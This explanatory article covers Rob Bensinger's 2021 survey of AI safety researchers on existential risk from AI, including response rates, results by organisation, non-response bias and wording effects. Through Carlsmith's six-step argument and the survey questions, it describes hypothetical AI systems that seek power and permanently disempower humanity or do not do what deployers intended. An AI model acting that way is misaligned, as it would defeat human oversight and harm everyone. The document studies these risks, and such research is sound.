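# Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI safety researchers on existential risk from AI

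## Why the survey was run and what it asked

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He wanted to know how likely they thought AI was to deprive humanity of most of its future. Forty-four replied. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger reported median answers of 20% and 30%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

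Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the clearest case, but humans could also survive such a catastrophe, for instance if AI systems permanently took all power and left them no say in what happened next. A war or pandemic from which civilisation recovered would not count, however many people it killed.

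Bensinger looked for respondents at six organisations. MIRI, his employer, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that then did mostly theoretical research on making very capable AI safe. OpenAI and DeepMind are AI developers that employ safety researchers; DeepMind merged with another Google group in 2023 and is now Google DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied large threats to civilisation at the University of Oxford, which closed it in April 2024. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and described its mission as unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

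### The argument that led to it

The survey came out of a disagreement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a long report on the danger that AI systems would seek power over humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he broke the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070:

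1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
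4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these probabilities to get an overall estimate of about 5%. For example, six claims at 60% each would give just under 5%, even though each is more likely than not.

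Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) to the forum on 28 April, and Bensinger objected in the comments two days later. He pointed out that a 5% estimate means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him very confident. He thought the world already looked like one heading for the disaster, and asked what further evidence people would expect to see if it were. He suspected that the method was at fault, because anyone who keeps adding steps to an argument and multiplying their probabilities will reach a low number whether or not the conclusion is true. He called this error the multiple-stage fallacy, though he granted that a claim with enough unlikely parts really is unlikely.

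He was far more pessimistic himself. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems able to match top human thinkers in two unrelated hard sciences were about as opaque as the systems of 2020, and if nothing had upended the world order before then. He thought both conditions were likely to hold.

Several people pushed back. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, denied that 5% and 95% are equally bold predictions. He argued that most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen, so expecting this one depends entirely on the argument for it, and that argument needs several things to go wrong together. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, suggested that if people were too bad at coordinating to prevent an AI disaster, one might expect a nuclear war some time after 1945, or many more plane crashes.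 He specified that he meant additional evidence of poor coordination, and did not deny that some already existed.

Carlsmith's number was only part of what bothered Bensinger, who thought that people in effective altruism had a habit of publishing low figures. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at "at least 10%". He gave no upper bound, so readers came away with the smallest number he would defend. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence over the next century at between 1% and 10%. "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism," Bensinger wrote. He argued that writers who fear sounding alarmist may each have a decent reason to understate the risk, but that the public still ends up with a skewed picture.

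As evidence that specialists were more worried than the range published by 80,000 Hours suggested, Bensinger repeated a claim he had first made in September 2017, after private discussion with researchers. He had written that at least 80% of safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, CHAI and FHI would assign a probability above 10% to the research community failing to solve at least one technical safety problem and the future permanently losing much of its value as a result. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had left out the view of at least four in five of these specialists without telling its readers.

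Shah asked the same day whether Bensinger still believed this and, if so, whether he wanted to bet on it. They would first have to agree on who counted as an AI safety researcher. Shah also doubted that the claim had been true in 2017, though with less confidence. On 1 May Bensinger replied that the two were e-mailing and that he would report back if they ran a survey to check. The first invitations went out on 3 May, five days after Carlsmith's post, and the answers did not support the 80% figure.

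Carlsmith had meanwhile replied that Bensinger's picture of the field outside MIRI was in some tension with what he had heard from the specialists he consulted, and that he would welcome more public data. But he did not regard these researchers as comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and he noted "strong selection effects". No survey result could remove these concerns. He would have been moved if experts in a field as large and established as climate science, with models as precise and a mechanism as well understood, had agreed on a much higher figure. A record of correctly predicting catastrophes decades ahead would also have counted.

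Another commenter, Max Daniel, explained why the selection is hard to correct for. If everyone's estimate of the risk is noisy but right on average, the people who overestimate it will find the problem urgent and go to work on it, making the field's average too high. But if some people are quicker to see a danger coming, they will also join early, and the field's average will be more accurate than the public's. A survey of the field would give the same high numbers in both cases. Bensinger accepted the point but still thought that 80,000 Hours should have openly stated its disagreement with the researchers.

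Part of the disagreement also came from comparing different quantities. Carlsmith's 5% covered one kind of catastrophe up to 2070. The 2017 claim had no end date and included any unsolved technical safety problem, so a person could consistently assign 5% to the first and 15% to the second. Carlsmith said that a probability above 10% was within his range, especially without the 2070 cutoff. When he used pessimistic and optimistic values for his six steps, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

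In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. He made his most recent public statement in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) puts a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no date and no breakdown into steps, so it is not strictly an update of the old one, but it is well above the 5% that started the argument.

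### The two questions

Bensinger asked respondents how likely they thought it that the "overall value of the future" would turn out "drastically less than it could have been". He then named two possible causes, one for each question:

- Question 1 (Q1): "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- Question 2 (Q2): "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

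Neither question had an end date or was conditional on anyone building very advanced AI, so respondents who thought such AI might never arrive had to allow for that in their answers. Q2 was about AI that departs from its deployers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. If a dictator used an obedient AI to take permanent control of the world, the future might be just as bad, but Q2 would not cover it because the AI would have done what the dictator wanted. Carlsmith's report also excluded misuse, though he told a commenter that he was worried about it too and had left it for another time.

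Three notes came with the questions. Note A defined technical AI safety research as good-quality work on getting highly capable AI to produce reliably beneficial results over the long term, so the term excludes work on laws, treaties or company policy.

Note B explains what Q1 means by "not enough" research by comparing our world with one as similar as possible in which civilisation puts a huge effort into technical safety. Bensinger's example uses whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running human minds on computers. Someone uses it to gather ten thousand top researchers, well managed and well coordinated, who work on safety for 200 subjective years, or two million researcher-years in total. They do all of this well before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Subjective years are years as the researchers experience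 them, and a fast enough computer could fit them into much less calendar time. Bensinger stipulated that the technology changes nothing else about the world.

A respondent then had to compare the two futures. A case counts towards Q1 only if our future goes badly and the other goes well, since the missing research then made the difference. If both go badly, even two million researcher-years would not have helped. Bensinger ruled out comparing our future with one in which God hands over a perfect program. By that standard, humanity could fall short even where no amount of human research would have closed the gap. He let respondents treat the two comparisons as the same if they thought the practical upshot was the same.

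It follows that a person can quite consistently give a lower answer to Q1 than to Q2, and Note C told respondents that Bensinger was asking both questions in case this happened. Take someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 40% and thinks that half of those catastrophes would happen even after the great research effort. The answer to Q2 is 40%. The answer to Q1 is only the half that research would have prevented, or 20%. In general, if the research could help only by preventing misalignment,

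Q1 = Q2 × (1 − s),

where s is the share of misalignment catastrophes that would happen anyway.

One respondent answered 26% and 66%, which makes s about three fifths on this formula, and gave three reasons for the gap. Two were doubts about whether anyone would use what research finds. The builders of the decisive AI system might apply a known solution badly or not at all, and making a system safe might always make it somewhat less capable, so that competition pushes developers to go without safety. The third was a doubt about what research can find, since the problem might have no solution.

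The formula fails if technical research would also remove dangers other than misalignment. In that case, the answer to Q1 can be higher than the answer to Q2. One respondent answered 73% to Q1 and 70% to Q2 because they put some weight on other AI problems with technical solutions.

Q1 was the question meant to test the 2017 claim, and Bensinger judged the two reasonably close. They differ when a safety problem has no solution. If researchers fail to solve such a problem and the future is ruined as a result, the 2017 claim comes true. Under Note B, the same outcome doesn't count toward Q1, because the ten thousand researchers would have failed as well. Someone who expected this outcome might have given the 2017 statement a probability well over 10% and Q1 a lower one, which makes Q1 a somewhat harsh test of Bensinger's prediction.

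Bensinger at first planned to ask only Q1. Carl Shulman, who commented on the phrasing, suggested adding something like Q2. With Q1 alone, respondents who thought the problem hopeless would have been hard to tell from those who thought it easy, since both would give a low answer. Bensinger had also planned to write only to technical safety researchers at the five organisations in his 2017 claim. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and including people who work on strategy and forecasting for advanced AI. Bensinger followed both recommendations, so the survey reached a wider group than the one he had made his prediction about.

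## Who was asked, who answered and how far they disagreed

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He asked a contact at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to forward it to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. The survey ran from 3 to 26 May, although some people did not receive it until 17 May.

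The figure of 117 recipients is rough. CHAI's contact gave a number from memory that might be off by one or two. FHI's contact shared the survey widely and thought that five to eight of his recipients might not qualify. Barnes posted it to 85 people in a Slack channel and told them to answer only if they fitted Bensinger's description. OpenAI's share of the 117 is her guess at how many of them fitted it.

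On these numbers, the 44 replies are a response rate of about 38%, or 40% without eight doubtful recipients at FHI. An error in the guess about OpenAI could change the rate more. In the August 2020 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, 75 of 135 researchers replied (56%), and their estimates of the risk were lower.

Of the 44 respondents, 26 ticked only the box for technical safety research and ten ticked only the box for governance or strategy. Two ticked both and six ticked neither. Stating an affiliation was optional, and 17 people left that field blank. None of the other 27 named DeepMind. Its researchers may be among the 17 or may not have replied, so opinion at DeepMind can't be inferred from the results. The 17 may also include the people who had recently left OpenAI.

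### The answers

The mean answers were about 30% for Q1 and 40% for Q2, each ten points above the median because some very high answers raised the means. These figures cover 43 people and exclude one respondent who gave ranges of 10–50% for Q1 and 10–90% for Q2 instead of single figures.

Few respondents gave answers near the average, and only three of the 43 answers to Q2 lay between 35% and 45%. The middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50% on Q1 and from 15% to 63% on Q2. The lowest pair of answers, 1.9% and 2%, came from a technical safety researcher at OpenAI who still put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%. The two highest pairs (98% and 96%, and 96% and 98%) came from researchers at MIRI.

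Many respondents had little faith in their own numbers. One at CHAI, who answered 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move those answers by tens of percentage points. Another had spent about three minutes on the question. The respondent who gave ranges called the reply a "conscientious semi-objection" and explained that no single figure stayed stable for long. So some of the spread between people is probably noise that would also appear if one person answered twice, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 98%.

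Where people worked explains some of it. The table gives mean answers by organisation, with the lowest and highest answers to Q2.

| Affiliation | People | Mean Q1 | Mean Q2 | Range of Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10–56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6–50% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–30% |
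| None given | 16 | 33% | 45% | 3–95% |

Most of these rows include too few people to represent an organisation. CHAI's 39% averages the answers of two people who disagreed widely, one answering 10% and 15% and the other 68% and 63%. MIRI's result is harder to attribute to chance, because all five of its respondents gave higher answers to Q2 than any respondent from the other four organisations. But 12 of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey either did not reply or did not say where they worked.

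Readers had mostly expected lower figures. On 28 May, before publishing the results, Bensinger invited guesses in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*. One reader expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on Q1, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. He overestimated how many respondents would come from MIRI, which alone would have made his guess too high, but he underestimated how worried people were both at MIRI and elsewhere. Another reader guessed the means for each organisation. His guesses were too low on both questions for all five organisations in the table, which he attributed to his own relative optimism. A few guesses were too high, including one of 69% for the Q1 mean.

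The technical safety researchers were more pessimistic than the strategy researchers. Among people who ticked only one box, the 26 technical researchers had means of 34% on Q1 and 42% on Q2, while the ten strategy researchers had means of 19% and 32%. The medians on Q2 were further apart than the means, at 35% and 16.5%. MIRI accounts for part of the gap, since four of the 26 technical researchers named it and none of the strategy researchers did. Without those four, the technical researchers' means fall to 28% and 36%. The strategy group is also small enough for one person to affect its means substantially. Without the respondent who answered 80% and 95%, they fall to 12% and 25%.

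The gap between answers to Q1 and Q2 was also wider among the strategy researchers. Most of it came from three of them, who answered 50% to Q2 but only 10%, 15% and 20% to Q1. One of the three wrote that work on deployment seemed really important and that Q1 appeared to exclude it.

### How much MIRI affects the average

Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI were more likely to reply than other people. They made up 17 of the 117 recipients, or about 15%, and five of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation, or about 19%. The difference is tiny, since one fewer reply from MIRI would have made the share four of 26, again about 15%.

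He did not adjust the results for this, but his spreadsheet contains enough to do so. The 27 people with a stated affiliation had a mean of 37% on Q2. MIRI's five averaged 80% and the other 22 averaged 27.8%, so giving MIRI the weight it had among the recipients yields

0.145 × 80% + 0.855 × 27.8% ≈ 35%.

The correction is two percentage points. Leaving MIRI out altogether gives 28%, a much bigger change, but that figure reflects only the views of people at the other organisations. MIRI's staff worked on the problem full time and belonged to the group Bensinger set out to survey.

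The 17 people who gave no affiliation make this less certain. The 16 who gave single figures averaged 45% on Q2, between the average for MIRI's five respondents and the average for the other 22 who gave an affiliation. If the 16 were a mixture of people who answered like those two groups, about five of them would have come from MIRI. MIRI would then account for ten of the 43 usable answers, and giving it its proper weight would lower the overall mean from 40% to 35%. This is only a guess about who they were, since anyone with a high estimate would look the same in the data.

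### The people who did not reply

The 73 people who never answered are a bigger unknown than MIRI's share. If their views differed from those of the 44 who did, the average is off by the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the difference between the two groups' means. This error, called non-response bias, is zero if the two groups think alike, however low the response rate. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the non-response rate and the amount of bias.

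Of the 117 people asked to take Bensinger's survey, 73 (62%) did not respond, so every ten points of difference between the respondents' and non-respondents' means would move the overall mean by about six points. Nobody knows what the non-respondents thought. If their mean on Q2 was 10%, the mean for all 117 people would be about 21% instead of the respondents' 40%. If their mean was also 40%, the overall mean would stay the same, and if it was 60%, the overall mean would be about 53%. These figures are calculated from assumed values and are not results of the survey.

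*Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* (Armstrong and Overton, 1977) shows how to calculate the lowest and highest results a survey could have had if everyone had answered. In its example, 80% of people respond, and 1% of those respondents plan to buy a new product. The true share is 0.8% if none of the nonrespondents would buy it and 20.8% if all of them would. If there is good reason to think nonrespondents are less keen, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1%. By the same reasoning, the mean answer to Q2 among all 117 people who received Bensinger's survey would be between 15% and 77%, or between 15% and 40% if nonrespondents were known to be less worried.

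People who are more interested in a subject are usually thought to be more likely to answer questions about it. Everyone who opened the survey could see Bensinger's title, "Existential risk from AI", and the most alarmed may have been the most eager to reply. But the recipients all worked on long-term AI risk, so even the optimists had an interest in the subject. Some people may also have not replied for reasons unrelated to how worried they were, such as a lack of time or a dislike of giving single probabilities, which led one respondent to give ranges.

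Guesses about the direction of non-response bias have a mediocre record. Armstrong and Overton asked three professors to predict it for earlier surveys, and the professors were right on 44%, 49% and 64% of the items. Assuming no bias would have been right on 46%. Telling other judges to rely on the respondents' interest in the subject did not improve accuracy.

Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that the replies could be skewed. Those who had followed his argument with Carlsmith might have anchored their own estimates to numbers they had already seen. Respondents might also have moved towards what they thought he wanted to hear, because they knew that he considered the risk high or that he worked at MIRI. He could see their names, which he removed before publishing the data. There may also have been pressure to give lower estimates. One reader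 recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% in the August 2020 survey, because he expected respected colleagues to say 10% and did not want to make himself or the community look weird.

As a partial check, Bensinger compared response rates by the date people received the survey. Leaving out respondents who gave no affiliation, the rates were about 30% for 3–4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15–17 May. The 27 respondents who did give an affiliation are only 23% of the 117 recipients, so he must have left out some recipients too, though he did not say which. The similar rates suggest that having less time to reply did not deter many people. But the rates would also have matched if only the most worried third of each batch had answered, so they don't show whether respondents' opinions were typical of all recipients.

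The standard check for nonresponse bias compares the answers of early and late respondents, assuming that people who need more time or more reminders resemble those who never reply. Armstrong and Overton found that the trend from the first wave of replies to the second correctly predicted the direction of bias for 89% of the items that were biased. Bensinger's batches can't be used for this comparison because they depended on when the survey reached people, not on how readily they answered. His public spreadsheet lists the replies in random order and without dates, so others can't use it to make the comparison either.

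A more direct method is to go back to some of the people who did not reply. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in an older survey, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. One conference speaker had refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire", and Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics in general were staying away. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by e-mail, but only three replied. Their answers gave no sign that the missing people expected human-level AI later, but were too few to settle the matter.

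Researchers can also leave a survey's topic out of the invitation. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitations to her surveys of thousands of AI researchers offer payment and describe the subject only as the future of AI progress. Only about 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part, but most of the rest could not have known it would ask about extinction. Bensinger could hardly have hidden his subject from colleagues who knew him and his views.

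Reweighting by organisation cannot remove this kind of bias either. According to the National Research Council, surveys overestimate volunteering in the United States because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. This holds within each demographic group, so weighting the groups correctly does not help. Similarly, if the more worried people at each of FHI, OpenAI and MIRI were more likely to reply than their colleagues, the 35% calculated above would still be too high.

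### The test of the 80% claim

Bensinger had claimed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give an answer above 10%. To test this, he looked at the 19 technical and strategy researchers who had named one of those organisations. Eleven of them (58%) answered above 10% on Q1, as did ten of the 15 who had ticked the technical box (67%). He called the first result "a far cry" from his prediction. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the original claim now looked doubtful and that he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

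The evidence against him is weaker for the technical researchers, the people he had originally meant to survey. If 80% of all such researchers were above 10% and these 15 were a random sample, ten or fewer of them would be above 10% about one time in six. On the same assumptions, the chance of 11 or fewer out of 19 is only about one in forty. Neither group was a random sample, so these odds only indicate how much results could vary by chance in samples of this size.

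The result also depends heavily on how answers of exactly 10% are counted. Five of the 19 respondents gave that answer, three of them technical researchers. If Bensinger had predicted answers of "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have matched his prediction, including 13 of the 15 technical researchers (87%). Someone who writes 10% may well mean anything from 8% to 12%. But the stricter test of more than 10% suits his dispute with 80,000 Hours, because an answer of 10% is still within its published range.

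He comes closer on Q2, where 15 of the 19 answered more than 10%, including 12 of the 15 technical researchers (exactly 80%). But Q2 is broader than his claim, because it also covers disasters in which researchers had found a solution but the people deploying the AI failed to use it.

All five respondents from MIRI gave more than 10% on Q1. Of the other 14 people in the test, only six did, including five of the ten technical researchers. This view therefore lacked a majority among respondents outside MIRI, although Bensinger had attributed it to at least four in five of these specialists.

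## How wording and method changed the numbers

Some of the spread came from the wording of the questions, and several respondents commented that their number depended on how they read a phrase. One had answered 50% to Q2 but thought the most plausible narrow reading would lower that to about 15%. The 50% included futures in which nobody ever builds very advanced AI. This respondent reasoned that people might need such AI to get close to the best possible future. Without it they would fall far short, and AI would in a trivial sense have failed to do what they wanted, because it was too weak to help rather than because it was misaligned.

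Another respondent answered 56% but would have answered 38% if they had read the question literally. They reasoned that deployers may want things that are bad for the future, so an AI that ignored the deployers could be an improvement. They guessed that Bensinger meant to ask about AI doing things that are systematically bad for the future, and answered that question instead. A third respondent answered 96%. They thought deployers might well not care what their systems did, but counted the resulting deaths as unintended because even careless people expect something other than instant death. If they had not counted those deaths, they would have answered about 85%.

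All three alternative answers are lower, but together they would reduce the mean on Q2 by only 1.5 percentage points, from 40.1% to 38.6%. The effect is larger within a small group. The respondent who hesitated between 50% and 15% was one of the ten strategy researchers, and an answer of 15% would lower their mean on Q2 by 3.5 points. Other respondents may have made similar choices without mentioning them. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left far more comments on substance, so there is less evidence of how the optimists read the questions.

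### Where the readings diverged

Respondents disagreed about whether Q1 covers safety research that exists but goes unused. The respondent who answered 68% to Q1 and 63% to Q2 included cases where some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it badly. The one who answered 10% and 12% left such cases out of Q1, and put Q2 slightly higher because the builders of AGI might ignore the research. For a third respondent, who answered 15% and 30%, it depended on what the ten thousand researchers in Note B were supposed to do. If they only hand a blueprint to whoever builds AGI, the builders may not follow it. If the researchers were meant to build the system themselves, this respondent's answer to Q1 would have been twice as high, about the same as the answer to Q2.

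The word "technical" caused more trouble. One person answered 20% to Q1 and 90% to Q2 because they thought technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Their 20% doesn't reflect optimism about AI, since by the formula given earlier they expected almost four fifths of misalignment catastrophes to happen even after two million researcher-years of technical work. The respondent who answered 73% to Q1 and 70% to Q2 expected technical work to help with other AI dangers too. Another answered 10% to Q1 and 5% to Q2 because they thought a big enough research effort might even fix the coordination failures that lead to nuclear war or climate change.

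Michael Aird, the reader who had guessed a mean of 14% for Q1, ran into the same problem when he worked out his own answer in a comment on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. He first put Q1 at 2.5%, then raised it to 4% after reading Note B. He thought ten thousand capable researchers with 200 years would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and would turn to moral philosophy and political science, even if this were forbidden and they had to disguise it as technical work.

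The phrase "wanted/intended" in Q2 was similarly unclear. A respondent who answered 80% and 70% asked whether it referred to what deployers want now or what they would want after reflection. Another, who answered 50% to Q2, included in their estimate the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy. An AI would then have to push people's preferences in some arbitrary direction and satisfy the new ones, which might produce a world they would have disliked had they reflected along a slightly different path. The respondent noted that this scenario was perhaps not a central example of what Bensinger had in mind.

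Respondents also imagined different alternatives to the actual world. Note B specifies an enormous research effort, but one respondent, who answered 50% to Q1, had pictured only alignment research going "much better". A smaller effort would presumably prevent fewer catastrophes, so this 50% may be too low for the question as written. Another respondent thought that a civilisation willing to fund Note B's project would also accept less competitive AI for the sake of safety, and that this alone would remove most of the risk. Note B excludes such changes, but it is hard to imagine the research effort without the attitudes that would produce it.

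Bensinger also posted the results on the Alignment Forum, where one reader wondered whether a few of the highest answers were mistakes. Those respondents might have given the chance of a ruined future *assuming* that AI is misaligned, instead of the chance that both happen. Another reader replied that at least one person in the field did hold estimates that high, and expected that the respondents had meant their answers.

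Bensinger also did not specify whether he wanted people's own reasoning alone (the inside view) or an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes account of what others think. Aird labelled his 4% as all-things-considered. One reader, surprised by the wide spread of answers, suggested asking for both and predicted that the all-things-considered estimates would be closer together.

### How much loss is drastic

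Both questions asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One respondent, who answered 20% to both, found this confusing because it might describe a wonderful future that could have been better still, as well as the destruction of the world. They gave a number between the lower one they would have given for destruction alone and the higher one they would have given if they had fully counted wonderful futures that fell short.

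After the results came out, a reader asked whether the loss of value in the questions was relative or absolute. If the future could be astronomically large, losing 0.1% of its value would be an astronomically large absolute loss, even though the future would still be 99.9% as good as it could have been. Bensinger answered that he had meant a large relative loss and had chosen the word "overall" and the survey's title to make this clear. In his view, losing one galaxy would not be enough, but losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe.

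That is a much lower threshold than other writers use. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Convergence Analysis reads both Ord and Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk, as requiring the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), suggests that the necessary fraction of potential lost could reasonably be 90% or 50%. She thinks some vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague.

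Bensinger looked up Bostrom's later work and accepted that it was closer to Ord's view than to his own. He still found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe. In his experience, it was more often useful to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than from a 90% loss. But because his definition was unusual, he thought it was perhaps better that he had left it out of the survey.

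Bensinger deliberately left out a threshold for how much of the future's value must be lost. Many of the AI disasters people worry about would destroy nearly all of it, and anyone who expects a failure to destroy at least 98% would give the same answer whether the threshold was 50% or 80%. The threshold can matter for respondents who also expect that AI could cause smaller losses. Someone who sees a 15% chance that AI destroys almost all of the future's value and another 15% chance that it permanently reduces that value by about a third would answer 30% by Bensinger's standard and 15% by Ord's. Someone who gave the partial loss no weight would answer 15% by either standard.

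Bensinger later said that he might do it differently in a new survey, and that a number would have made it easier to calculate expected values. The reader who had raised the problem proposed asking about several thresholds between 1% and 99%, but not asking anyone about all of them, since seeing one might influence the answer to the next. The answers would have shown whether the choice of threshold mattered. The reader could imagine most safety researchers giving nearly the same answer at every threshold, but also large differences.

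### A broader question with lower answers

The August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggests that wording was not the only factor. They asked AI safety and governance researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The 75 replies had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, compared with 40% and 30% for Bensinger's Q2. Individual answers varied enormously in both surveys. In the 2020 survey they ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

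The 2020 figures should have been higher than the 2021 ones, because Clarke and his colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes deliberate misuse, wars caused by AI, and futures in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. Anyone who puts the risk from misaligned AI alone at 40% should put this wider risk at 40% or more.

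The gap between the surveys is wider if only the risk from misalignment is counted. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also reports how people divided the risk between scenarios, assuming an AI catastrophe had occurred. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. Half of 23% is about 12%, less than a third of Bensinger's mean for Q2. This conversion is rough, because people with high overall estimates may have divided them differently and some of the unlisted scenarios may also have involved misalignment. Clarke and his colleagues also asked people to imagine that effective altruists and like-minded groups did no further work on AI safety or governance. Even then, the mean was 32%, still below Bensinger's.

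MIRI's share of the respondents explains part of the difference. Only one of the 43 people who named an affiliation in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. If MIRI had the 2020 weight among Bensinger's 27, their mean on Q2 would fall from 37% to

0.023 × 80% + 0.977 × 27.8% ≈ 29%.

That would close more than half of the gap in means, even without adjusting for the broader question. It would narrow the gap in medians much less. Excluding MIRI respondents, the median answer to Q2 among people who stated an affiliation was still 26%, compared with 10% in 2020.

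The surveys also went to different organisations. Clarke and his colleagues contacted MIRI, FHI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, and many smaller groups and independent researchers, but not OpenAI or DeepMind. They looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about the risk, while Bensinger wanted anyone who did long-term AI research. He guessed that his group therefore included more alignment researchers who had thought little about forecasting. But OpenAI's six respondents had the lowest mean of any organisation in his results, so including them probably lowered his average. The 16 respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, all of which received both surveys, averaged just over 30% on Q2. Unless different people at those organisations replied in 2020, the smaller groups in Clarke's survey can't explain the whole gap between the two surveys.

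Bensinger put more emphasis on the answer format. He let respondents write any number, while the 2020 survey offered a menu running from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of its options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. He argued that offering such fine distinctions between low probabilities makes low answers look normal and expected. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to find 65%. This order could have anchored people to low numbers, though he doubted that it mattered much.

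The middle option on this menu was 20%, so a respondent who assumed the middle option was a typical opinion would have leaned towards a fairly low figure. The median answer, 10%, is also where the steps between options change from one percentage point to five. This may be a coincidence, since 10% is a popular round number and several of Bensinger's respondents chose it without any menu. To measure the menu's effect, someone would have had to randomly assign people from the same group to the two formats.

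One of the people who ran the 2020 survey suggested that wording also contributed to the difference in results. Some of that survey's respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite a definition that included other outcomes, and so left out part of the risk. Bensinger's "drastically less than it could have been" was supposed to mean much the same thing but sounds more likely to happen. A reader added that comparing the future with its full potential invites high estimates, because humans are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly and small differences in the arrangement could have huge effects. Bensinger said this was why he had avoided asking about any shortfall, however small. But he didn't avoid the problem entirely, since one respondent's answer was a compromise between reading the question as about a disaster and reading it as about a merely imperfect future.

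Anchoring could have raised or lowered the answers, because people who had followed the forum argument had seen the low figures from Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours as well as Bensinger's high ones. A wish to agree with Bensinger would more clearly have raised them. Aird granted that this might have happened but would not have expected such a large effect.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the answers in each survey had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible for opinions this varied, two random samples of 43 and 75 people from the same population would usually have means within about six points of each other. The actual gap was 17 points. The six-point gap that remains after adjusting for MIRI's share could easily be chance, but only if one ignores that the 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe.

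### Earlier estimates and the pressure to sound moderate

Aird kept a public database of existential risk estimates, and he placed Bensinger's results about fourth highest among some fifteen earlier estimates of the risk from AI. This surprised him, because he expected a survey of 44 people, many of them at the same organisations as the earlier estimators, to fall near the middle. The table gives some of the estimates from the May 2020 version of Aird's database.

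| Estimator | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| James Fodor, 2020 | Existential risk from unaligned AI within 100 years | 0.05% |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% (median) |
| Rohin Shah, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | about 5% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | about 10% |
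| Paul Christiano, 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value from failure to align AI | about 10% |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | Humanity not surviving AI | 33–50% |
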